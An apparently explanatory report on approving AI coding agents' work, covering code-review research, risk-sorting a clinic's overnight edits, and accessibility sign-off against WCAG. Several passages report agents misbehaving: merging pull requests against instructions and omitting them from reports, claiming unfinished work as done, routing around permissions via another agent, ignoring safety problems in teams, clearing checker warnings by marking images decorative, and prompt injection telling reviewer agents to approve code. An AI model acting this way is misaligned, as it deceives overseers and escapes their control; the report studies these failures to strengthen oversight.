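Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, points to other research that ranks code review among the more effective ways of finding bugs. Much of that research studied slow, formal inspections, so it doesn't contradict Microsoft's findings on everyday reviews. An engineer rushing through 2,400 lines in a morning should expect results closer to Microsoft's.

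### Reading every edit

A good reason to read every edit is that somebody may later have to explain the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked when they were deciding how to connect their systems. Single edits are also easier to follow than a large diff, since each has one purpose.

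Few teams can keep reviewing agents' code line by line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers who use coding agents, 69% of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. About half also had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

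These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicate or suspect. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the results fit the LeadDev survey and the findings of a July retreat run by the consultancy Thoughtworks. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) lists those findings, the first of which is that the bottleneck has moved from generating code to verifying it.

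Looking at every edit doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

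The agent's users built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. Everyone then had to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better because they had started with better games. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the agent's users did worse. Users who accepted edits automatically also tended to understand less, though this is only a correlation.

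The students answered from memory, while a reviewer has the code on screen. Both tools also used GPT-4.1, an old model. Even so, the study suggests that an engineer could click through 50 diffs and learn little about how the booking service now works. Engineers can quickly test their understanding by explaining, without looking at the code, what stops two patients from booking the same slot in revision 50. If they can't explain it, they haven't yet understood the change.

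### Reading only the combined change

The approval applies to revision 50, and only the combined diff shows everything that will change for patients. It also leaves out work that the agent later undid, which saves an hour and a half of reading at the clinic.

Someone who reads every edit still needs to see the edits' combined effect. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied the published controls on coding agents inside AI companies in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and found that reviewers judge code changes one at a time, so nobody gets feedback on how many changes together affect the rules that protect a system. The clinic's double booking is a small example, because three individually acceptable edits together removed every safeguard against it.

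The drawback is the size of the change to be reviewed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large changes or changes across many files difficult to review. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something, because the fix might have changed other parts of the code. If each repeat review also took the engineer six hours, two rounds of repairs would raise the total to 18 hours.

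The engineer can avoid most of that repetition by noting which revision they read. Git can then show only what has changed since, which may be 30 lines instead of 2,400. The tests still have to run again in full.

### Approving the plan and the evidence

Many developers already rely on substitutes for reading the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer thought nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product manager wanted. That condition is hard to meet, and edit 17 doesn't meet it because its tests check for the agent's interpretation of "the day before".

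The best-known experiment in leaving agents' code unread is by Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a popular book on making programs readable. On 23 July 2026 he posted that his strategy was to read none of his agents' code, because reading it would lose him the benefit of their speed. He put the code through unit tests, written scenarios, quality measures, mutation testing and other checks, and had "very high confidence" in code that passed them all.

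The post divided programmers into those who insisted on reading every line and those who thought reading code was a mistake. Martin's approach became known as *no-look coding*. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a programmer who started in 1981 and led teams on several Microsoft products, supports it. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then accepted that reading had never been foolproof. He thinks the process only has to beat the human one, and he doesn't claim that it does yet.

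By 19 August, Martin was writing that he "barely" looked at the code, and that controlling the agents was hard work that took all his engineering skill. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes the cycle he had settled into, in which one agent diagnosed problems in the running program, others fixed them and audited the fixes, and another repaired whatever the audit found. By October, Seemann noted, Martin had "walked back" his use of this setup. Seemann doesn't mention Martin going back to reading code, so the change shouldn't be counted as support for having people read it. Martin's posts give no defect counts, and his confidence may come largely from decades of experience in knowing which checks to demand.

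The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had no such experience. She couldn't read the code, so she had to judge evidence about it, and she learned to distrust that evidence. For important tests, she had the failure recreated on purpose to see whether the test would detect it. Over six months her project built up a large set of checks, which covered 69 of the 84 items that Ferris and Bonilla took from public security guidance and US health-privacy rules. That is impressive for someone without software training, although a check can cover an item and still work badly.

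Several of hers did. Besides the backup monitors that never confirmed a usable backup, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If 15 of 20 checks pass and the other 5 never run, such a report shows 100%. The worst was a monitor that mistook long but legitimate jobs for failures and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted the practice's work.

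Reading the platform's booking or payroll code would probably not have revealed these faults, because they were in the evidence itself. Anyone who approves on evidence should therefore ask four things about each check:

- Did it observe the result that matters, or only a step on the way?
- Is there proof that it ran?
- Would a missing result be visible?
- What can it set off if it is wrong?

The agent's closing report is also evidence and needs the same scrutiny. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Reports can also leave things out. For example, the report from the research session at Bashi AI omitted the two pull requests the agent had merged against instructions.

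At the clinic, the morning report might describe the reminders as finished even though the agent could never connect to the text-message service and had tested against an imitation of it. The engineer can find this in the session log, or ask a separate agent to list every command that failed. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

### When evidence can replace reading

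Approving code changes without reading them works best when everyone already knows what the result should be. Google had a process for this long before coding agents. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* explains that as the codebase grew, it became harder to run all the tests affected by a sweeping change and to keep every file up to date until the merge. Engineers now split such a change into many small ones.

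Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* sets out a central review before work that may involve tens, hundreds or thousands of changes to the Chrome browser's code. Senior engineers mainly check that the plan is worthwhile and properly documented. The person making the changes can then approve them across the whole codebase, so the owners of each part don't all have to.

The process is efficient because the changes are usually versions of one simple change, such as replacing an old function with a new one in thousands of places. Someone who understands the plan and a few examples can predict the rest. The clinic's 50 edits are all different, so someone who approved the plan and read three of them would still know little about the other 47.

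A more striking example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, as Claude's only supervisor. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need over 1,300 hours just to read the original, and 11 days contain only 264 hours, so he could not have reviewed the new code line by line in that time.

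Sumner had a working program to compare with the new one, which is better than a specification. He also used trial runs and agents that looked for faults in other agents' work, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reported that it started 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed otherwise. Willison found signs of the new version in his own copy. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence about rare faults or security holes. Still, the case shows that a small team can put a very large unread change into wide use without obvious harm.

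The clinic can use the same idea for any edit that isn't supposed to change behaviour. After edit 22, which removed duplicated code, the program should give the same answers as before for any sequence of bookings. An automated check can test this over thousands of sequences, but it will find the fault that edit 22 helped to cause only if it runs on the final revision. The old program can't supply the right answers for edit 17, which was meant to change the rules.

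### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus thinks that requiring people to review agents' code is a "dead end". He gives three reasons. First, agents can do everything teams want from review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes. Second, people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so their review of agents' code provides no real assurance, and they can't keep up with the volume. Third, as reviewing agents improve, they leave fewer faults for people to find, while human review costs the same.

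Monperrus's point about volume is convincing, and the surveys support it, but the rest of his argument needs better evidence. He presents no new experiment, and his two main sources on reviewing ability date from 2022 and 2023, before today's agents. Agents have surely improved since then, but those papers can't show that agents now find the faults people find. For the claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, he cites the 2015 paper on Microsoft, which is about people reviewing other people's code.

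He also relies on agents' success on benchmarks that count a fix as correct if it passes the tests, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such fixes. Anthropic's own review system takes about 20 minutes on average, and a language model can give different answers on different runs, so he is wrong to call agents' reviews "instantaneous" and "deterministic".

The third part of Monperrus's argument depends on which faults remain. Suppose an agent leaves 100 faults and a reviewing agent finds 80. A person who finds half of all faults, regardless of which ones the first reviewer missed, will find 10 of the remaining 20. A second reviewing agent may be better than the person on average but miss nearly the same faults as the first, and so find only 4. If people also miss the same faults as agents, Monperrus is right and human review adds little. Nobody has measured this overlap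 between people and agents well enough to settle the question.

Monperrus acknowledges that a model reviewing code for security may overlook the kind of weakness it tends to write. He suggests combining agents built on different models, using specialised security reviewers, and training agents to admit uncertainty. The independent-verifier experiment suggests, however, that a second company's model won't necessarily find more. Agents, unlike people, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text hidden in the code instructs the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus admits that nobody has fully solved this problem.

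Despite his paper's title, Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must answer, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Edit 17 belongs in the last group, because only the manager knows what "the day before" was meant to allow. In practice, he argues for sorting changes by risk and setting a higher threshold for human attention than most teams use today.

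### What reviewing agents find and miss

The most detailed figures on agents that review code come from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026. Its system sends several agents to look for bugs in each pull request, check one another's findings and rank them. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Among pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, 84% had findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

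These figures show that the agents find plenty of things worth mentioning and raise few false alarms, but not how much they miss. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that the system catches "pretty much every bug", according to Fortune (2026). However, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Those bugs had already got past earlier checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average, but they are also the kind that reach users.

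A review costs $15 to $25 on average, so the clinic could have all four layers of its stack reviewed for $60 to $100. That is much cheaper than six hours of an engineer's time, so there is little reason to skip it. The clinic should give its reviewing agents the manager's plan as well as the diff. In an example from a course by Anthropic, the plan requires a page to store its data because another system accepts only 50 requests a second. A reviewing agent finds that the page instead fetches the data on every view. An agent that saw only the diff would have had no reason to object.

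Adding more agents can make each one less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

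With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program for harm. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to focus on safety.

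The most reliable remedy was to have the manager agent write down the safety requirements first, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file. Because the two goals conflicted, a team that missed more cases also saved money, so the gap doesn't only reflect incompetence. But the clinic could have the same problem if it gives one reviewing agent the database, another the booking rules and a third the calendar. One agent should also be responsible for the whole service, with a short list of things that must never happen, starting with two patients being booked into the same slot.

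### Sorting changes by risk

Anthropic is one of the few companies to have described in detail how it divides review between people and agents. Claude now writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In March the company still described approval as a human decision. By June, Fung (2026) reported in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that people on the Claude Code team reviewed only areas where their expertise mattered, such as legal questions, security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system.

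In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, held in July, Willison (2026) asked whether a person still read every line of code. Cat Wu, of the Claude Code team, said that a named owner reviews the most critical changes to the core of the product by hand. Agents alone review a growing share of changes to its outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this point, starting with human review of everything. It stopped human review of particular files once the agents seemed to be catching every problem in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull requests that caused it to a set of tests for the reviewing agents.

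Clinton describes further safeguards. At first, a new reviewing agent only comments on changes while people decide whether to approve them, and the security team tries to get harmful changes past it. Anthropic logs every automated approval with its reasons, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. In one case, an agent that investigated outages had no permission to change code, so it messaged another agent asking it to release the fix. A required human review stopped the release. Permissions therefore have to specify which other agents an agent can ask for help.

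These accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the tools and hasn't published the rate of faults in the code that agents alone reviewed. "Catching every problem" can only mean catching every problem that somebody later found. Other teams also lack Anthropic's records. To be 95% confident that a reviewing agent misses fewer than 5% of faults of a certain kind, a team would have to test it on 59 faults of that kind and see it catch them all (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). The clinic has no such record, so for now its agents should comment but not approve.

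A team should also agree on its rules before the next long chain arrives, because people don't sort by risk very well on their own. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2%. Developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve agents' actions without looking closely. But when asked where they wanted an agent to stop and check with them, developers mostly chose sensible points. About 65% named changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% named unclear instructions.

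### Sorting the clinic's 50 edits

A simple formula can help the engineer decide what to read first:

value of reading an edit = chance of a fault × chance that reading finds it × harm ÷ reading time

Edit 8, which stopped the database from rejecting duplicate appointments, has 40 lines and takes six minutes to read. Edit 48, which tidies the reminder system's log messages, has 120 lines and takes 18 minutes. If the two edits are equally likely to contain a fault, and a fault in edit 8 would do 100 times as much harm, a minute spent reading edit 8 is worth 300 times as much as a minute spent reading edit 48. The harm figures are guesses, but with differences this large they don't need to be precise.

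The size of an edit is not enough to decide whether a person should read it. Anthropic's reviewing agents once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in, and the engineer responsible said they wouldn't have caught it. The decision should depend more on what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the edit weakens a safeguard or gives the code access to something new. The three lists from the comparison of revisions 0 and 50, which cover tests, permissions and dependencies, provide part of this information. A separate agent can suggest a level of review for each edit, but only a person should be able to move an edit to a less careful level.

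| Treatment | Edits | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer reads every line | 3, 8, 15–18, 22, 33, 45, 46 | 700 |
| An agent reads the code, and the engineer tries out the behaviour | 13, 14, 19–21, 23–32, 34–38, 42–44 | 1,500 |
| An agent reads the code, and the engineer reads a random sample | 1, 2, 4–7, 9–12, 39–41, 47–50 | 800 |

The first group has only ten edits. Edit 3 moves all existing appointments into a new table, which would be hard to reverse once patients start booking again. Edits 15 to 18 control who may book or move which appointments. Edits 22 and 33 change how the service finds free slots, which almost everything else depends on. Edits 45 and 46 add code that reads patients' records and sends some of the contents to an outside text-message company.

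The second group contains things people can see working or failing, such as the calendar's buttons and the times reminders go out. The third contains changes that are easy to undo and unlikely to hurt anyone, such as new database columns that old code doesn't use.

The engineer's three hours could go as follows:

- 20 minutes to check the sorting and the three lists
- 105 minutes to read the first group
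- 25 minutes to try out the second group, as a break halfway through the reading
- 28 minutes to read four edits chosen at random from the third group

The random sample is more likely to catch a repeated fault than a single mistake. If just one of the 17 edits in the third group is faulty, the sample of four has a 24% chance of including it. If five share the same fault, the chance of picking at least one rises to 79%. Finding one would be a reason to read the rest of the group.

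If the engineer had read only edits 13 to 28, they would have seen edit 22 but not edit 8 or edit 33, and would probably have missed the double booking. With the new sorting, the engineer reads edit 8 early and asks what now prevents duplicates. The answer depends on edits 22 and 33. The engineer may still miss the connection, but they read all three edits within the same hour.

The engineer should read edit 17 with the plan open, but it is more important to ask the manager at nine o'clock whether "the day before" means 24 hours. If it doesn't, the agent has to correct the rule, the tests and probably the calendar page.

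After the repairs, the engineer reads only what has changed since revision 50, and all the tests run again, including the random bookings. The service releases whatever has been merged by noon, so if the new revision isn't ready by then, the engineer can leave it unmerged and patients will keep using the old version for another day.

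## Signing off on accessibility

The engineer's plan for the morning allows 25 minutes for trying out the calendar and other visible features, and most people would do that with a mouse. Some of the clinic's patients can't control a mouse, so they move through a page with the keyboard. Others are blind and use a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. Both groups could find the calendar unusable even if it works for the engineer.

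Before signing off on accessibility, a reviewer has to establish that people with disabilities can perceive the product, operate it and finish the task they came for. Automated checks help with parts of this, but they are weakest at showing whether people can finish the task.

### What the guidelines require

The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The current version, 2.2, dates from 5 October 2023. W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* lists nine new success criteria and one that W3C removed. A success criterion is a statement about a page that is either true or false, for example that every function works from the keyboard. Each criterion belongs to Level A, AA or AAA. Most organisations aim for AA, which means meeting all the A and AA criteria.

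Meeting the criteria is only the first of five conditions for conformance. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026), a guide to judging whole products, lists them all:

1. The page meets every criterion at the chosen level.
2. The whole page does so, with no part left out.
3. If the page belongs to a process, every page in that process conforms.
4. The page relies only on features that people's browsers and assistive software support.
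5. Any content that doesn't conform leaves the rest of the page usable.

The UK Department for Education's guidance *Determine conformance* illustrates the second condition with a page that has an embedded Power BI report, a set of interactive charts. If the charts are inaccessible, nobody can say that the page conforms, even if the rest of it does.

The third condition matters most for a chain of edits. W3C defines a process as a series of actions that a user has to take to complete an activity. Suppose booking an appointment takes three pages, for the calendar, the patient's details and the confirmation. If the confirmation page fails, none of the three conforms. An approver has to judge the whole booking process, because a single edit to the calendar can't conform or fail to conform on its own.

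### What a checker can decide

An accessibility checker is a program that loads a page and applies fixed rules to its code. Some of those rules need no judgement. For example, a screen reader may not identify the phone number box on the booking form unless the code connects the box to the words "Phone number" beside it. The checker reports any box that has no label connected to it, but it would accept "Field 7" as a label.

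Contrast between text and background is a matter of arithmetic. The formula, as W3C defines it, is:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The checker finds each luminance in three steps:

1. Divide the colour's red, green and blue values by 255.
2. Convert each result *v* with ((*v* + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4, or simply *v* ÷ 12.92 if *v* is below about 0.04.
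3. Add them up as 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue.

A grey with all three RGB values at 119 has a luminance of 0.1845. On white, its contrast ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.2345, or 4.48. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5 at Level AA, so this grey fails. With all three values at 118, the ratio is 4.54 and the text passes, although hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart. For large text, which W3C defines as at least 18 points, or 14 if bold, the minimum is 3.

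Most other questions are only partly mechanical:

| Part of the page | A checker can tell | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Form fields | Whether each has a label | Whether the label says what to enter |
| Images | Whether a text description exists | Whether it conveys what the image is for |
| Text | The contrast on a plain background | Whether people can read it over a photograph, or when they enlarge it |
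| Keyboard use | Whether certain controls are out of reach | Whether a patient can finish, in an order that makes sense |
| Error messages | Whether the code connects a message to its field | Whether the message helps the patient correct the mistake |

The order in the fourth row is the focus order, the sequence in which the Tab key moves the focus from one control to the next. The control with the focus responds to the next key press. If the focus jumps from the calendar to the foot of the page and then back to the list of times, the page still has a focus order, and a checker can't detect that it is a bad one. Checkers are similarly limited with enlarged text. HTML5 Accessibility's *A tools errand* (2025), which goes through the criteria one by one, points out that a tool can simulate zooming in but can't verify that people can still read and use the result.

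W3C's *Understanding ACT Rules* explains that each test rule covers only certain aspects of a criterion, so checking the whole criterion typically also requires a person. A page that fails a rule can still conform if it offers an alternative version that meets the guidelines.

### How much the checks find

The accessibility team at the UK's Government Digital Service built a page with 143 deliberate barriers and ran ten checkers on it. According to *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017), the best checker reported 37% of the barriers as errors or warnings. Another reached 41% if its prompts for manual inspection are counted. Google's popular developer tools found 17%. All ten together missed 42 barriers, or 29%, including links distinguished from other text only by colour.

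These percentages depend on which barriers the team chose to plant. One reader, Steve Green, objected that the page had no date pickers or custom form controls, which cause many of the serious failures he sees and which tools handle badly. He thought the results made the tools look better than they are. His objection is relevant to the clinic, whose calendar is a date picker. Another reader, Wilco Fiers, who helped lead W3C's work on test rules, thought such an unrealistic page would skew the results, and pointed out that a tool designed to avoid false alarms will miss more real faults. The tools have changed since 2017, so the ranking is out of date.

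Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* uses real pages and reports a much higher figure. Deque sells accessibility testing tools, so it benefits if customers think automation finds a lot. It pooled first audits of more than 13,000 pages or page states, which its staff had examined both by hand and with its free checker, axe-core. The audits found 294,958 issues, and axe-core detected 57% of them.

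The older measure gives only 32% for the same data, because the checker found issues under 16 of the 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. The two figures differ because some kinds of issue are far more common than others. Low-contrast issues made up 30% of the total, and the checker found most of them.

| Criterion | Issues in the audits | Share the checker found |
|---|---|---|
| Text has enough contrast | 88,714 | 83% |
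| Controls have a name and role that software can read | 48,287 | 54% |
| Images and similar content have a text alternative | 23,701 | 68% |
| The focus order makes sense | 9,553 | 0% |
| Everything works from the keyboard | 9,412 | 2% |
| People can see where the focus is | 7,312 | 0% |
| Screen readers announce status messages | 1,337 | 0% |
| The page identifies errors in text | 668 | 0% |

Deque argues that the number of issues is a better guide to how much repair work is needed. That is reasonable for budgeting, but it can mislead an approver. If a page has ten pale grey captions and one Confirm button that the keyboard can't reach, a checker that finds only the captions has found 91% of the issues, but a patient who relies on the keyboard still can't book. Across the three keyboard and focus criteria in the table, axe-core found 234 of 26,277 issues, less than 1%.

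*What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (Roselli, 2022) reproduces slides in which Steve Faulkner, an accessibility specialist, attributes the jump from about 30% to 57% to the change in how Deque calculates the figure. One slide shows Parsing crossed out, a criterion about badly formed code that accounted for nearly 12% of the issues. W3C dropped this criterion from WCAG 2.2, and without it the checker's share falls to 53%. In its 2025 slides, Deque promised new rules that would find up to another 10% of issues by volume.

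W3C's *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* states that tools "can not determine accessibility, they can only assist in doing so". Many sites would still be better if their owners acted on what the tools do find. In February 2026, WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, ran its checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. Ott's *This still not for everyone* reports that the share of home pages with at least one detected error rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, the first increase since 2020. Six kinds of error, the same ones every year, made up 96% of all those detected.

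Pages also became larger. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives an average of 1,437 elements per page, up 22.5% in a year. Errors per thousand elements fell from about 43 to 39 because pages grew faster than errors did. This lower rate is little help to someone who has to get past all the barriers on a page.

### Letting an agent repair what the checker reports

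Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* connects the poor results with growing reliance on automation and AI. The scan can't test this link because it detects the errors on a page but not whether a person or an agent wrote them.

A coding agent can run an accessibility checker itself. Deque's *The State of Accessibility 2025* (2025), a set of conference slides, shows an agent connected to the company's tools. The agent looks up the requirements, writes the code and runs the checker on it, while a developer supervises. Deque is describing its own product, so the slides aren't evidence of how accessible the finished pages are.

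Deque's audits allow a rough estimate of the most that such an arrangement could achieve. The audited pages had about 23 issues each. If an agent had fixed every issue axe-core reported without introducing new ones, about 10 per page would have remained, including nearly all the keyboard and focus issues. Fixing only the contrast issues would have removed a quarter of the original total.

Contrast suits automatic repair because the agent can calculate a darker shade and the checker can confirm the result. Declaring a page's language and connecting an already visible label to its field are similar. In all three cases, the right answer is known or can be calculated.

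Repairs that involve meaning are less safe. If the checker reports that a map to the clinic has no text description, the agent could write a good one, or it could mark the map as decoration, which tells screen readers to skip it. Either change clears the report, but with the second, a blind patient never learns that there are directions. Marking the map as decoration is the accessibility version of fitting code to the tests. The simplest protection is to have the agent list every label, description and error message it wrote, and every image it marked as decoration. Someone who knows the clinic could read the list in a few minutes.

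An agent can go beyond the checker's rules by pressing keys in a browser and looking at what happens. In its guidance on automated testing, the University of Wisconsin–Madison considers AI-assisted tools promising for barriers that were previously hard to assess automatically, but warns that they work by inference. An agent's review of the calendar is useful for the same reasons as its review of the code, but it doesn't show the clinic what a patient will experience.

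### Three edits that shut out keyboard users

At revision 0 of the clinic's service, a patient picks a day in the calendar and a panel of free times opens, with a Confirm button inside it. Patients who use the keyboard press Tab to move between controls, Enter to choose a time and Escape to close the panel. Overnight, the agent makes these changes:

- **Edit 30** keeps the focus inside the panel while it is open, so pressing Tab on the last control leads back to the first. Developers often do this to stop people from wandering into the page behind a panel.
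- **Edit 34** moves the Confirm button to a bar at the bottom of the screen, where people on phones are more likely to notice it.
- **Edit 37** clears the chosen time when the panel closes, so that nobody confirms a time they had decided against.

Any two of these edits are harmless without the third. Without edit 30, the patient can press Tab to get from the panel to the bar. Without edit 34, the button is still in the panel. Without edit 37, the patient can close the panel, keep the chosen time and move on to the button.

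With all three edits applied, a patient who chooses Tuesday at ten and presses Tab finds that the focus keeps cycling within the panel. Pressing Escape frees the focus and lets the patient reach the Confirm button, but it also clears the chosen time. A patient using a mouse notices nothing, because the bar stays visible and clickable.

The checker passes every revision because all the controls have names, the contrast is sufficient and each control can receive focus when nothing else is open. The test suite passes too, because its booking test clicks Confirm directly. Revision 50 arguably meets the criterion that forbids keyboard traps, since Escape always works. But it fails the broader criterion that everything must work from the keyboard, and because the calendar is part of the booking process, the other pages in that process no longer conform either.

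The engineer's sorting puts all three edits in the group whose behaviour the engineer tries out. If the engineer didn't use a mouse for those 25 minutes, they would find the fault almost immediately. In *Websites need to be accessible to be inclusive* (2022), Andrew, a specialist on the team that monitors British public-sector websites, says that a few presses of the Tab key and a quick automated check usually give an idea of how accessible a site is. For a small number of sites, his team also goes through whole tasks, such as booking a journey without a mouse.

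A script can repeat part of this on every revision. It has to get from the first page to a confirmed appointment using only key presses. It must not be able to place the focus on a button directly, because then it would pass on revision 50. The script also can't show whether a patient would give up after 90 presses of Tab, so someone still has to complete the booking by hand.

### Which rules apply, and from when

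The European Accessibility Act took effect across the European Union on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). It covers many consumer services, including online shops and banking. For web pages, the practical baseline is still WCAG 2.1 at Level AA.

In the United States, a 2024 rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also requires WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, for the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments. The first deadline was 24 April 2026. Four days before it, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both deadlines:

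| Government body | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Population under 50,000, and special districts of any size | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

Nordqvist gave the same current dates on 28 November in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026). The dates could still change, because the Department may propose further amendments to the rule during the extension, according to *Deadlines to Comply with ADA Web Accessibility Requirements Extended by One Year* (Coates' Canons, 2026).

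The Department decided that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to the bodies the rule covers. In a letter it cites, a member of Congress argued that current technology, including generative AI, can't reliably repair science and mathematics materials at scale without human oversight. He was arguing against a rushed introduction and the Department mentions no test results, so this is weak evidence about what agents can do. An association of schools feared that the original deadlines would lead to "rapid, procedural box-checking". Disability and accessibility organisations opposed any delay, and one said a delay would severely harm disabled people.

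The postponement affects the technical standard, but Title II's general ban on discrimination still applies. The rule also covers websites and apps that a government provides through a contractor. If a county of 80,000 people ran the clinic and bought the booking service from a software company, the service would have to comply by 26 April 2027.

A team that meets WCAG 2.2 at Level AA also meets version 2.1, except for the Parsing criterion, which 2.2 removed. The clinic can therefore sensibly aim for 2.2 wherever it is.

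### A procedure for signing off

Much of what follows is adapted from W3C's evaluation guide, which is meant mainly for finished products. Nobody has tested this adaptation on long chains of edits by AI agents.

**The checker should run on every edit.** It should test each state of a page, including the calendar with its panel open and the form with an error showing, because it tests only what the page contains at that moment. The agent can then repair any new failure before making the next edit. The record should show the tool's version and any rules or parts of the page that the agent excluded, since an agent can also pass by switching off a rule. The list of failures is more useful than a single score. W3C warns that such scores can mislead, and a page with a very high score may still have the Confirm button that nobody can reach.

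**The approver should go through every changed journey with the keyboard, then with a screen reader, on the revision that will be released.** W3C's guide starts with the standard route, where nothing goes wrong, and adds the alternatives that people often need. At the clinic, the journeys are booking and moving an appointment. One essential alternative is picking a slot that has just gone, because once the agent has repaired the double booking, the patient will get a message refusing it. A blind patient won't know about the message unless the page makes the screen reader announce it, and axe-core found none of the 1,337 problems of that kind in Deque's audits.

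The engineer's three hours are full, but the keyboard check needs no knowledge of code, so the manager or a receptionist could do it in about ten minutes per journey. Using a screen reader takes practice, and a beginner may blame the page for their own mistakes, so the clinic should find someone who uses one regularly.

**The team should test with disabled people at set points.** W3C strongly recommends this but does not require it, because disabled people may run into barriers that experts overlook. Nobody can arrange these tests between half past eight and noon, so the team should schedule them in advance. Sensible times are before the first release of a redesigned journey, such as the rebuilt calendar, and then perhaps twice a year. If the work arrived as a stack and the old calendar works with the new rules, the clinic could merge the database and booking rules and hold back the new calendar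 until a few disabled patients have tried it.

**Write a dated report that names the revision.** Under W3C's guide, a public statement must give the date, the version and level of WCAG, the product it covers, the technologies the product relies on, and the browsers and assistive software it should work with. The guide doesn't ask for a revision identifier, but a date alone is too vague for software that can change 50 times overnight. The clinic's internal report might begin like this:

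> On 9 December 2026, we evaluated revision 53 against WCAG 2.2 Level AA. The evaluation covered booking and moving an appointment, including the "slot no longer free" message. Both can be completed with the keyboard in Chrome and Firefox. With the NVDA screen reader in Firefox, booking works, but moving an appointment does not, because the screen reader never announces the new time. The moving journey therefore does not conform. We have not evaluated the clinic's other pages, and no disabled patients have tried the new calendar.

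This report makes no claim about the clinic's whole website. W3C doesn't allow such a claim based on a sample, because unexamined pages may contain failures.

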